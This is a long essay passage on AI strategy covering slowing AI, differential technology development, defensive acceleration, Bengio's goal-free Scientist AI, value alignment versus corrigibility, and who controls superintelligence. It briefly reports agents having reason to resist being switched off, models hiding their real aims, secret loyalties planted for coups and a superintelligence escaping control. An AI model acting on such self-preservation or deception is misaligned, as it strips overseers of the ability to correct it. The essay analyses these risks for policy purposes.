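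Both sides have to consider whether slowing AI is feasible. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that the hard questions about slowing AI concern what is achievable and desirable in practice, above all between countries. It expects that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and notes that governments have considerable leverage because few companies make up the supply chain for advanced chips. If the will appears late, the most useful early work is to prepare for it. Someone who thinks buying time should come first can accept this, since a government can't enforce a long pause without inspectors and verification technology.

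Fist and colleagues combine the two approaches. If automated research crosses a danger threshold, they would give companies incentives to move people and chips from the riskiest work to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would slow the riskiest work and help make use of the extra time. Fist and colleagues remain unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, because governments might carry it out badly.

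In the lever comparison, faster safety research makes a year of delay more useful if launch is near, but less useful if it is distant. If launch is five years away, an extra year removes 3.0 percentage points of risk when the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, and 3.3 points when it falls by 20 per cent. If launch is ten years away, the extra year removes 1.7 points at the slower rate but only 1.1 at the faster one, because fast research has already removed most of the risk. People who expect superintelligence soon therefore have more reason to want both, while those who expect a long wait can treat good safety research partly as a substitute for delay.

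## Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Speeding up safety research and delaying AI both make it more likely that people will know how to control superintelligence before they build it. Many researchers care mainly about this order, and about arrival dates only because they affect it. Differential technology development tries to change the order directly, by advancing risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones.

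The order of past inventions was often an accident. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg sees no strong reason why long sea voyages had to come before vaccines. He thinks the opposite order would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World.

### From banning to reordering

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed the strategy because he was pessimistic about bans. He thought people probably couldn't prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. A ban that is sometimes violated may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but with self-replicating nanobots a single violation could be fatal. People can still affect how fast each technology develops, and perhaps the order in which technologies arrive. In biology, Bostrom wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological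 weapons for as long as possible.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* considers a stronger claim, the *technological completion conjecture*, which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could provide. Scientists threatened with a funding cut often argue similarly that somebody else will do the work anyway. In passages that *Differential technological development* quotes, Bostrom replies that it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context. He also notes that scientists almost never raise this objection to a funding increase, although it would apply equally well.

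In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) argues that Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, since an imperfect ban can still be worth having, like the locks on a house. Public opposition also seems to have stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without an outright ban, by making them too expensive to develop.

### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

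*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) adapted Bostrom's idea for governments and research funders. The published version (2024) renamed both the paper and the approach *Risk-sensitive innovation*. The approach's main precedent is climate policy, in which governments have deliberately advanced low-emission technologies. The table uses Sandbrink and colleagues' definitions, but carbon capture and clean energy are Sandberg's examples.

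| Technology | How it reduces risk | Example outside AI | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Modifies the risky technology | Carbon capture at a coal-fired power station | Training that stops a model from deceiving its users |
| Defensive | Protects people without modifying the risky technology | A vaccine against an engineered virus | Software that repairs security flaws before attackers use AI to exploit them |
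| Substitute | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Solar power | A model that can only design drugs, used in place of a general AI agent |

A safety technology protects people only from the systems that use it. If one company learns to align its models, a hostile government can still build a model without using the method. Nielsen calls this the stability problem, and notes that a few years after an enormous team builds a frontier AI system, tiny teams can often outperform it. Defensive technologies help with this problem, because a repaired operating system resists attack no matter who built the attacking model. A substitute helps only if people use it in place of the riskier technology.

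Even a good safety technology may arrive too late to fit easily into existing practice. In the 1960s, the United States began adding permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use, to its nuclear weapons. Sandberg reports that the armed forces resented them, that installation lagged for years, and that someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

### A defence that arrives two years early

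Suppose a cheap desktop machine that can print a virus's genes will arrive in January 2035, and software to stop it printing dangerous ones will arrive in January 2036. A funder persuades some engineers to move from the printer to the software. The printer now arrives 18 months later and the software 18 months earlier. The average arrival date is the same, so technology as a whole advances no faster or slower. But the software now arrives two years before the printer instead of one year after it.

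If each year of exposure carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, the risk changes as follows.

| Case | Printer | Software | Period of exposure | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default trajectory | January 2035 | January 2036 | 1 year | 2% |
| Engineers change jobs | July 2036 | July 2034 | None | 0% |
| Everything comes ten years later | January 2045 | January 2046 | 1 year | 2% |

The ten-year delay only postpones this danger. The default is also somewhat worse than it looks, because printers sold during 2035 might stay in use without the software.

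If everyone knew the dates, the software would only need to arrive early enough to be installed before the printer arrives. But forecasts are often wrong, so a longer lead helps in case the software is late. Suppose the software is equally likely to arrive on time, three years early or three years late. The average exposure is then 20 months on the default trajectory, 12 months if the planned dates coincide, and 4 months if the software is due two years before the printer.

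This example concerns a state risk. For a transition risk, the defence has to be ready when the transition begins. If a superintelligence escaped control on its first day, an alignment method that arrived a week later would be useless.

### Can people tell which technologies are dangerous?

Sandbrink and colleagues say the approach is useful only if people can anticipate or identify a technology's effects and can change its timing relative to other technologies. Their analysis suggests that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper's 2022 version, examines historical cases of each in his own chapter.

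Some predictions about technology have been badly wrong. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop the stealth bomber.

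Other effects were easier to foresee. Long before the first nuclear weapon was built, people could tell it would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs, because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones. Quantum computers, once fully developed, will be able to break nearly all current encryption, so the US National Security Agency, Google and others are already working on replacements. Sandberg thinks foresight is generally easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. He expected language models to enable new kinds of scam simply by getting better at language. But he warns that the effects of general-purpose technologies are unpredictable, and AI is an extremely general technology.

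Nielsen is more doubtful. President Reagan's proposed missile shield looked defensive, but many analysts thought it would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. A brain–computer interface might help people keep up with AI, or it might let a government influence their thoughts. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who denies it to the other side. The earlier vaccines in Sandberg's example would have saved people in the New World only if the Europeans had shared them.

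Opinions about AI have changed too. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence and surveillance among the technologies worth promoting because they could reduce many risks. Nielsen suspects few people would now include work on superintelligence, and he expects surveillance to increase risk by default. He wonders whether people simply judge technologies by the danger most discussed at the time, which in 2002 was nanotechnology.

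A protective technology can also shift risk onto other people. The forum post *Thinking Out Loud* gives the example of large cars, which protect their passengers but endanger people in smaller cars.

Imperfect foresight can still be useful. Suppose a funder correctly identifies protective technologies 70 per cent of the time. If a mistake does as much harm as a correct choice does good, the funder's average project achieves 40 per cent of the benefit of a correct one. If a mistake does three times as much harm, the average project makes things worse. This favours projects that would do little damage if the funder had misjudged them. Better screening of DNA orders qualifies because the worst likely result is some wasted money and delayed experiments, whereas a new kind of surveillance could do much more damage.

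Sandberg adds that people who disagree about a technology's consequences often disagree less about what would make it safer. Nielsen recommends repeated independent assessments, because a technology's effects can change as it develops. *Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether engineers could design technologies that work only when used for defence. That would make foresight less important, but the device would have to detect an attack.

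### Can people change the order?

Attempts to hold back technologies have had mixed results. American export controls on encryption largely failed in the 1990s because code is easy to copy. But a 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, and countries have largely supported it. Sandberg concludes that bans can work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when one authority makes the decisions. Training a frontier AI model requires large, visible data centres, but many people want the result, and a finished model is as easy to copy as encryption software.

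Sandbrink and colleagues, quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, say that delay may be difficult unless one actor or a few coordinating actors lead the field. They suggest that international organisations may have the most influence over technologies that affect global power. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) says that a partial slowdown could backfire, because the more careful developers are less likely to win the race if only they slow down.

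Speeding up a protective technology avoids that problem, since nobody has to hold back. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought their technology forward by at least a decade, but each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. He considers solar power a better precedent. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price by 89 per cent, so governments that subsidised early, expensive panels helped make later ones cheap for everyone.

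It also takes fewer people to start a useful project than to prevent a harmful one. Suppose 20 laboratories could each release a dangerous organism, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that this is safe. There is then a 64 per cent chance that at least one will release it. Researchers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. The same effect helps protective technologies. If each of 20 funders independently has only a 5 per cent chance of recognising a project's value, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pay for it, provided that one funder can afford it alone.

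Money is most likely to help when a technology acts directly on the cause of a problem, people can agree on whether it works, and engineers can improve something that already exists. Screening DNA orders does well on all three. Alignment research acts directly on the cause, but researchers may struggle to tell whether a method has worked if the model can hide its real aims.

### Why companies build too few defences

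Companies build protective technologies when their customers can see the danger. Nielsen's example is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three Comets crashed in the first year, the aircraft never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer jets. He calls this feedback from harm to improvement a *safety loop*.

The loop works badly when harm is delayed, hard to measure, or spread among people who never bought the product. Suppose a safeguard would cost an AI company $1 million a year and prevent an expected $100 million of harm from engineered pandemics. If the company and its customers would suffer only a thousandth of that harm, the safeguard is worth $100,000 to them, so they won't pay for it. A chatbot that gives customers wrong prices will probably improve without a charity's help, but the pandemic safeguard may need a subsidy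 or a law. Nielsen also mentions taxes on risk, though a harm that nobody can measure is difficult to tax.

Societies may correct part of this imbalance as they grow richer, as they do in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, but perhaps too slowly to help with AI. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), several years of differential development could be quite valuable if transformative AI might come soon.

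### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, turned a similar idea into a political programme in a November 2023 essay. He calls it *d/acc*, or defensive acceleration. According to the wallet company imToken, the "d" also stands for decentralisation and democracy. The page for Buterin's talk *The d/acc Vision* (2024) says the programme's fields include defence against biological threats, computer security and tools that help the public work out what is true.

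d/acc is narrower than Bostrom's original strategy because it also requires decentralisation. Mass state surveillance might catch more terrorists, but Buterin wants protection that doesn't depend on a powerful central authority. Better air filters or more secure software would reduce risk without giving anyone that kind of authority.

When Buterin restated the programme in January 2025, he added two strategies for AI, according to Coinlive. One is legal liability for AI users, the companies that offer AI to them and the developers who build it. The other is a worldwide "soft pause" that would work through industrial computing hardware. The soft pause would slow AI development, although imToken describes d/acc as accelerating in a different direction rather than braking. It also seems to need more central control than the rest of the programme. Adding it makes sense if Buterin thinks defences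 may not be ready in time however fast people build them.

AI can itself help to build defences. In 2025 Forethought examined AI tools that help society handle risk. Such tools might forecast dangers, check whether countries are keeping a treaty, or find flaws in software. They can't arrive before models are capable enough to run them, but there is often a further delay before anyone builds them. Suppose a model good enough to check a treaty exists in 2028 but nobody builds the tool until 2030. A team that had already collected the data and won the inspectors' trust might finish the tool within six months of the model's arrival, which would bring it forward by 18 months without speeding up the model.

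Nielsen has gradually come to think it at least plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop adequate defences, a prospect he finds unsettling. If they do, reordering cannot put all the important defences before superintelligence. Alignment methods would have to come first, so that people could trust superintelligence to build the rest.

### When one technology brings another

Sometimes advancing a safer technology also advances a more dangerous one, a problem called *technology coupling*. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27* summarises Bostrom's main example from *Superintelligence*, which is brain emulation, a detailed computer copy of a human brain. An emulation might inherit human values, so it could be safer than other kinds of AI. But researchers trying to copy the brain may first learn enough to build *neuromorphic* AI, which uses some of the brain's methods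 without copying any person's brain.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ordinary AI carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, brain emulation 5 per cent and neuromorphic AI 40 per cent. If a push for emulation has an even chance of producing neuromorphic AI instead, the average risk is 22.5 per cent, which is slightly worse than doing nothing, even though emulation is the safest of the three. The push would be worthwhile if the chance of getting neuromorphic AI were below about 43 per cent. Even successful emulation might only postpone part of the danger, because people could still build other AI later.

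Coupling is especially common in computer security. A model that can find flaws for engineers to repair can usually find the same flaws for criminals to exploit. When defense and offense rely on the same ability, nobody can develop one before the other. However, a developer can let defenders use the model a few months before everyone else. This works only if, in that time, defenders repair the flaws and no rival releases a similar model.

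Coupling can also be a reason to advance a technology that looks dangerous in isolation, if it leads to a strong defence. So it makes sense to compare packages, each made up of a technology and the others it is likely to bring with it.

### Safety research that speeds up AI

Alignment and capabilities are also linked, because more reliable models are more profitable. Nielsen and many others argue that some safety work has plausibly sped up superintelligence and may have done harm.

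A safety technique that also accelerates AI can still be worthwhile if its safety benefit is large enough. On the curve from the earlier sections, the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. If a technique brings the launch forward from five years away to four and a half, the lost research time raises the risk from 29.5 to 31.1 per cent, so the technique must reduce the risk by more than 1.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. A breakthrough in detecting deception might easily do that, but a small improvement that mainly makes chatbots more pleasant probably wouldn't.

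AI companies often argue that they have to build more capable systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen accepts this for the companies' own systems, but thinks building them is likely to be destabilising because it will lead to other systems that are much more capable and not aligned. The argument is also convenient for companies that would want to build more capable systems anyway.

Researchers can partly avoid the problem by choosing work with little commercial value. For example, a device that lets two countries check each other's data centres doesn't make anyone's model more capable. But some of the most useful alignment methods will probably be commercially valuable, and companies are more likely to adopt a method that also improves their products. A ban on all safety research that might speed up AI would therefore exclude much of the research that companies would use.

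### Remedies that come after the harm

People cannot design some defences until they have seen what goes wrong. Engineers could hardly have designed good crash protection before there were cars, for example. Sandberg mentions the *Collingridge dilemma*, which is that people could influence a technology most while it is new, but are rarely aware of it then.

One answer is to let a new technology spread slowly. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a regulator who limits how quickly a technology scales up while people learn whether it is harmful. In an extension of the model, people can also make a harmful technology safe, and this can be harder when it is more widely used.

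Suppose people need two years to find a remedy when a harmful product has one million users, but five years when it has ten million. If total harm is the number of users multiplied by the years they are exposed, the small launch causes 2 million user-years of harm and the large one 50 million, so limiting the launch to a tenth of the users reduces the harm to a twenty-fifth.

A slow launch doesn't help if the first serious accident kills everyone, which Bostrom feared could happen with nanobots. For such dangers, people have to rely on theory, experience with weaker systems and defences that work against many threats. Fast vaccine development, for example, is useful against a virus nobody has seen yet. There may be no equally general defence against a misaligned superintelligence, which could look for gaps in any defence.

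A late remedy can still be worthwhile when the harm is gradual. Sandbrink and colleagues find that the approach may be useful even after some harmful technologies have spread widely. Clean energy, for example, arrived long after coal but can still prevent a great deal of warming.

### When does order differ from date?

Changing the order in which technologies arrive still means changing their timing, because at least one has to arrive earlier or later. The blog post *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* observes that someone who wants AI in 50 years rather than 5 may really want certain defences to come first. If those defences were just as likely to come first with AI arriving in 5 years, this person would have no reason to prefer the later date.

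How much the distinction matters depends on how much delaying the threat also delays the defence. If each year of delay to the threat delays the defence by k years, the defence gains 1 − k years on the threat. In the gene printer example, the software had to gain three years on the printer.

| Effect on the defence of delaying the threat | k | Delay needed for the defence to gain three years |
|---|---|---|
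| Carries on as before | 0 | 3 years |
| Slips half as much | 0.5 | 6 years |
| Slips almost as much | 0.8 | 15 years |
| Slips equally | 1 | No delay is enough |

If k is 0, delaying the threat by three years changes the order as much as bringing the defence forward by three years, and the distinction between delay and reordering mostly disappears. The choice between them then depends on which is easier and on what else each would affect. If k is close to 1, delay is a very inefficient way to change the order. Treaty negotiations probably have a low k, since diplomats don't need next year's model to keep working. Alignment research that depends on experiments with the newest models has a higher k. Ord's question of which kinds of progress to advance is most important for defences with a high k, because a general slowdown would delay them too.

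*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) provides some evidence from a model of AI development, comparing rules that would each use up a year of a developer's lead if safety research were as productive as the model normally assumes. If the research is only a quarter that productive, a pause during which safety work continues lowers the risk of catastrophe by 20.5 percentage points, while a ceiling on risk raises it by 20.1 points. The ceiling slows development so much that the danger, though lower in any one month, lasts many more months. The comparison depends on how the model scales its hazards, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

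Delaying one technology also changes its order relative to all the others. Delaying superintelligence might let alignment methods arrive first, which is good, but it might also let self-replicating nanotechnology arrive first, which Bostrom wanted to avoid. McAleese doubts that countries could coordinate well enough to delay every dangerous technology together. He still thinks delaying AI alone by another year might be beneficial, because AI probably poses the largest transition risk.

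Reordering requires somebody to name the defence that should come first, while a delay can also help with defences nobody has thought of and give norms and institutions time to grow. The post on ordering calls the protection from delay less targeted but also less brittle. Someone confident that the world needs better DNA screening should work on that, but someone who expects the most important safeguards to be ones nobody can yet describe has a stronger reason to want AI to come later.

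## Changing what is built and who builds it

Reordering speeds up some technologies and delays others. People can also change what kind of system AI is, what aims it has, who controls it and what work it does. In principle, none of these changes has to affect when AI arrives.

### A system without goals

AI companies increasingly build general-purpose agents, which act on their surroundings to achieve goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

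How much agency a system has depends on how intelligent it is, how strongly it pursues goals and which actions it can take. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can't move, may be brilliant and still have no way to affect the world. Developers can therefore make a system less dangerous by limiting its knowledge to one field, restricting its actions or letting it plan only a short way ahead.

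The paper's main proposal, *Scientist AI*, is a system without goals. A world model produces theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. A doctor could ask how likely a compound is to shrink a tumour, and the system would estimate the chance without trying to bring about either result. Even an estimate can influence events, as when a forecast that a candidate will lose discourages her supporters from voting. The system could therefore make predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist.

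Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if that probability exceeds a set limit. For example, an agent that manages a city's water might propose a million small adjustments a year, one of which would poison the supply. A guardrail that catches 99 per cent of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of safe ones would very probably prevent the poisoning. It would also block about 10,000 harmless adjustments a year, and an operator under pressure to cut costs might loosen the guardrail.

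Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and more computing power brings the system closer to it. That guarantee holds only with unlimited computing power, so any real system would only approximate the solution.

The design is also easy to undo. Someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking which action would best achieve a goal, taking that action, reporting what happened and asking again. Bengio and colleagues would rely on security measures and laws to prevent this. Companies and armies have strong competitive reasons to prefer agents, and the paper concludes that only global coordination can solve that problem. Countries might agree on limits more easily if they could get many of AI's benefits safely. Scientist AI might also change when superintelligence arrives, since one of its intended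 uses is to help build it.

### Which aims?

Two equally capable agents can have very different aims. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes three approaches to making AI safe. A *value-aligned* AI wants to do good. A *corrigible* AI accepts correction, so people can stop it if it behaves badly. A *controlled* AI couldn't do harm even if it tried, perhaps because other systems check its actions.

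MacAskill thinks value alignment deserves more weight, partly because leaders will rely on AI for advice. If a president asked an AI adviser how to postpone an election she expected to lose, a merely corrigible adviser might draft the decree, while a value-aligned one would try to talk her out of it. Value alignment might also improve the outcome if AI did take power. An AI that cared somewhat about people might leave them a flourishing society on Earth and use only the resources of other solar systems.

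Developers might get an AI's values slightly wrong, and the system might then resist correction. MacAskill suggests giving AI good methods of moral reasoning instead of a fixed set of values, because a system with somewhat flawed methods might discover its own mistakes. He doubts that companies will do this. They want predictable models that avoid political controversy, and a model that keeps revising its moral views could embarrass them.

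Companies already make some of these choices in public documents, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's model spec. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* uses "character" for traits such as how obedient, honest or altruistic an AI is. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue that work on character is worthwhile even though competition limits which traits companies can choose, because the limits are loose and some changes have large benefits and few drawbacks. Training a model to refuse to help with a coup seems a good example, since very few paying customers want that help. But the refusal offers little protection if the company's chief executive can secretly remove it.

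### Who is in charge?

MacAskill argues that if AI improves fast enough, the organisation that builds superintelligence could become something like a world government. It would decide whom the system obeys, most obviously its own board, and the system's labour might soon make up more than 99 per cent of the economy. He would prefer superintelligence to be built by a group of countries together, or by a single country where power is widely spread. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, he argued that a coalition of democracies would be safer than any single actor.

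One precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Countries joined under interim agreements, began to negotiate permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Temporary terms would also suit an international AI project, because nobody yet knows how it should be run or what rights, if any, AI systems should have.

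Countries outside the project would need a reason not to start their own. MacAskill suggests that the leader could promise to share the benefits, because 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie. The two amounts are equal on average, so the argument works only if the last fifth of the pie adds less than a fifth of the total value. That is plausible for wealth, since a country that is already a hundred times richer gains little from more wealth, but less so for military power, where coming second may be worth very little.

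A single project also concentrates power. With no serious rivals, it could slow down without losing its lead, but its leaders could more easily seize control, for instance by giving the AI a secret loyalty to themselves. Buying military AI from several companies would make a coup harder, but those companies would then be competing with each other.

Other countries could gain influence without building frontier models. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already make essential or nearly essential parts of the chip supply chain, and MacAskill would like America's democratic allies to strengthen that position. They could then bargain over how the leading country uses AI. But new chip factories would add to the world's computing power and might make superintelligence arrive sooner.

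### Assisting people or replacing them

Economic incentives affect the kinds of AI that firms buy, and so the kinds that developers work on. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson have proposed a pro-worker programme that includes changing how labour is taxed. Suppose a firm pays a clerk $50,000 a year, plus $15,000 in payroll tax and $5,000 for an AI assistant, for a total of $70,000. An autonomous system that can do the same work costs $60,000, so the firm replaces her. Without the payroll tax, the clerk and her assistant would cost $55,000, and the firm would keep her. The autonomous system becomes available on the same date either way, but developers have more reason to improve assistants without the tax.

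This works only while the prices are close. If the price of the autonomous system fell to $30,000, the government would have to pay the firm $25,000 a year to keep the clerk.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, give a reason to expect the gap to widen. A cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without human workers. The essay comes from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy.

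In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that people at risk of losing their jobs will pay for tools that keep them competitive. He thinks this market needs support early, while ordinary people still have money to spend. If automation replaces too many workers first, tools that assist them might become like nuclear power, which was once feasible but is now too expensive compared with the alternatives. Another problem is that the same general model can often either assist workers or replace them, so a firm may buy an assistant for its clerk this year and replace the clerk with the assistant's successor next year.

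### Why an early choice might last

A redirection would have little long-run value if competition undid it within a few years. But early systems may shape later ones, an effect called *path dependence*. In a post for AI Impacts, Katja Grace expects events to unfold quite differently if the first roughly human-level AI is a brain emulation than if it resembles GPT. She thinks this might justify a lot of care even if AI couldn't cause extinction, because the first available path may lead to a much worse future than others within reach.

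Sunk costs are one cause of path dependence. Once people have built a spread-out American city around the car, it is hard to give it a dense centre for pedestrians. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, discussed this example on the 80,000 Hours podcast, but he thinks people probably overstate path dependence in general, because some technologies were much more viable than their rivals. Electric cars might have failed in the early twentieth century even with far more investment.

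AI could make choices last much longer than city plans do. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, treats lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about some feature of the future, from many possible outcomes to a few likely ones. A government could train an AGI to enforce its constitution and put it in charge of every military and police robot. It could also store copies of the original AGI in several places and use them to check whether the working versions have drifted. MacAskill compares consulting these copies to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain what the US Constitution meant.

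A regime might not need all this technology at the start. It could use ten secure years to make the next 20 secure, then use those to secure another 40, a process that MacAskill calls *lock-in escape velocity*. If it had a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each of these periods, it would have a 35 per cent chance of lasting through ten of them, or more than 10,000 years. If that chance halved with each period, the regime would have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. The process works for good constitutions as well as bad ones, so it matters who has power at the start.

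### Is a better future worth as much as survival?

If such choices can last, they resemble Ord's enhancements, whose value grows with the length of the future. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) compares their importance with that of survival. The expected value of the future is S × F, where S is the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe such as extinction or an AI takeover, and F is the value of the future if it does, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

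MacAskill's example uses 80 per cent for S and 10 per cent for F, close to his own views, so the expected value of the future is 8 per cent of that of the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10 to just 12.5 per cent would be worth as much as eliminating the risk.

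The ratio depends heavily on these guesses. If S were 99 per cent and F only 1 per cent, it would be about 9,800, but if both were 80 per cent, the two gains would be equal. The ratio also measures only the room for improvement. Since the model multiplies S by F, equal proportional increases in either are worth the same. For example, raising the chance of survival from 80 to 81 per cent is worth as much as raising F from 10 to 10.125 per cent. Someone choosing between them therefore needs to know which increase is easier to achieve.

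MacAskill considers this the weakest part of his case and claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds his arguments surprisingly robust but warns that many of the proposed interventions may achieve nothing.

He also thinks preventing human extinction may be worth less than it seems, because another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or aliens might settle this part of the universe. He estimates that if their civilisations would be as good as ours on average, preventing our extinction might be worth 75 per cent less. This possibility doesn't reduce the value of improving AI's aims, since an AI that took over would probably build a civilisation of its own.

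MacAskill thinks people today have almost no idea what the best futures look like, so he wants to aim for *viatopia*, a state in which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful reflection. Spreading power widely fits this aim better than building today's favourite values into every AI.

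### Is the course of AI already fixed?

According to the technological completion conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important capability as long as research continues. Barnett and colleagues make the much stronger claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever anyone decides. They compare technological development to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley. If they are right, people can choose only when AI arrives and who gets there first. Barnett and colleagues want full automation soon because they expect it to bring medical cures and enormous wealth.

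Their main evidence is that people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to make aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. According to *Progression of the Inevitable*, five people have claims to inventing the steamboat. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it only two years later.

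These cases suggest that the loss of one inventor rarely delays an invention for long. They are weaker evidence that nobody can change how a technology develops or who has it. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in 1937, two years before their countries went to war. In that war, it could matter a great deal which side had the better aircraft. A list of parallel inventions also leaves out everything people could have invented but didn't.

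Both sides cite the Aztecs. Barnett and colleagues note that after more than 10,000 years apart from Europe, the Aztecs had irrigation, currency and tax officials much like those of Spain. Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. He adds that the ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens, and that nobody built anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century. A determinist can answer that these gaps eventually closed, but Drago objects that no example could then count against the theory. Even a ten-year gap could matter for AI if lock-in happened during it.

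Drago's other examples, the Moon landings and the donors who funded OpenAI without expecting a return, are less helpful. They show that people can make a technology arrive sooner, which Barnett and colleagues accept.

Barnett and colleagues also accept that societies can do without a technology if they have a good substitute. Countries that reject nuclear power can burn gas, but nothing could replace nuclear weapons, and many countries built them. The essay treats human cloning as a special case, because cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. AI would offer an advantage quickly, so a country that refused it would fall behind. This argument is strong against giving up advanced AI altogether, but much weaker against choosing between two kinds of AI that are almost equally useful, because each could substitute for the other.

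Dafoe's research on technological determinism suggests when such a choice can last. Scholars who study inventions in detail tend to find people making choices, while those who study change over centuries tend to find trends that nobody controlled. Dafoe thinks both can be right. In his account, a new technology gives people new options, and "military–economic competition" forces them to take those options.

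Dafoe's main example is Japan, where the Tokugawa shoguns put gun-making under central control and restricted it. Japan still had guns, but over roughly 200 years its weapons fell far behind those of Europe and America. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and after about 15 years of upheaval Japan began to modernise as fast as it could. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, suggested that the sea had protected Japan for so long, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom. Britain similarly kept local power stations, which arguably suited its tradition of local democracy, until they became too expensive and it built a national grid between the two world wars.

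All of these cases are compatible with Bostrom's answer to the completion conjecture, which is that it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context. *Differential technological development* reprints a footnote in which he explains how believing that a technology is inevitable can lead well-meaning people to build something harmful. Suppose an invention brings a small benefit to its inventors and a larger harm to everyone. Someone who is sure that others will build it anyway will conclude that they can't prevent the harm and might as well take the benefit. If ten laboratories reason this way, the invention arrives partly because each expected others to build it.

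*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes debates about AI's future as mainly philosophical disagreements about technological change, but the history narrows the disagreement. *Are Technologies Inevitable* concludes that policy can probably greatly change the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major ones tend to appear eventually. That seems the best reading of these cases. It suggests that people will build very capable AI at some point, but leaves open whether it will have goals of its own and who will control it.

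### Can a redirected path stay ahead?

A company that chooses a safer but slower kind of AI might have only a few months before a competitor overtakes it, whereas Japan had two centuries before a stronger power forced it to change course.

Suppose agents double in usefulness every 12 months, while a safer design takes 18 months to double. Suppose also that customers abandon the safer design once agents are twice as useful as it is. The table shows how long the safer design would be used before customers abandon it.

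| Situation | Time until customers switch to agents |
|---|---|
| Both start equally useful | 3 years |
| Safer design starts twice as useful | 6 years |
| Equal start, but limits slow agents to doubling every 15 months | 7.5 years |
| Equal start, but limits slow agents to doubling every 18 months | Never |

A head start helps the safer design for a few years, but only limits on agents can keep that design competitive indefinitely. Redirecting AI therefore usually means delaying the undirected path, if that path is faster. AI's benefits might not come much later, though, since patients could still get new drugs developed with the safer design.

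Some redirections need no such delay. Refusing to help with coups makes a model hardly less useful, so competition gives companies little reason to remove the refusal. Dafoe suggests that even without special funding for safety research, the market might have produced today's main alignment techniques about two years later, because a misaligned assistant is a bad product. He therefore favours work that the market won't do in time, such as research on systems that hide their aims.

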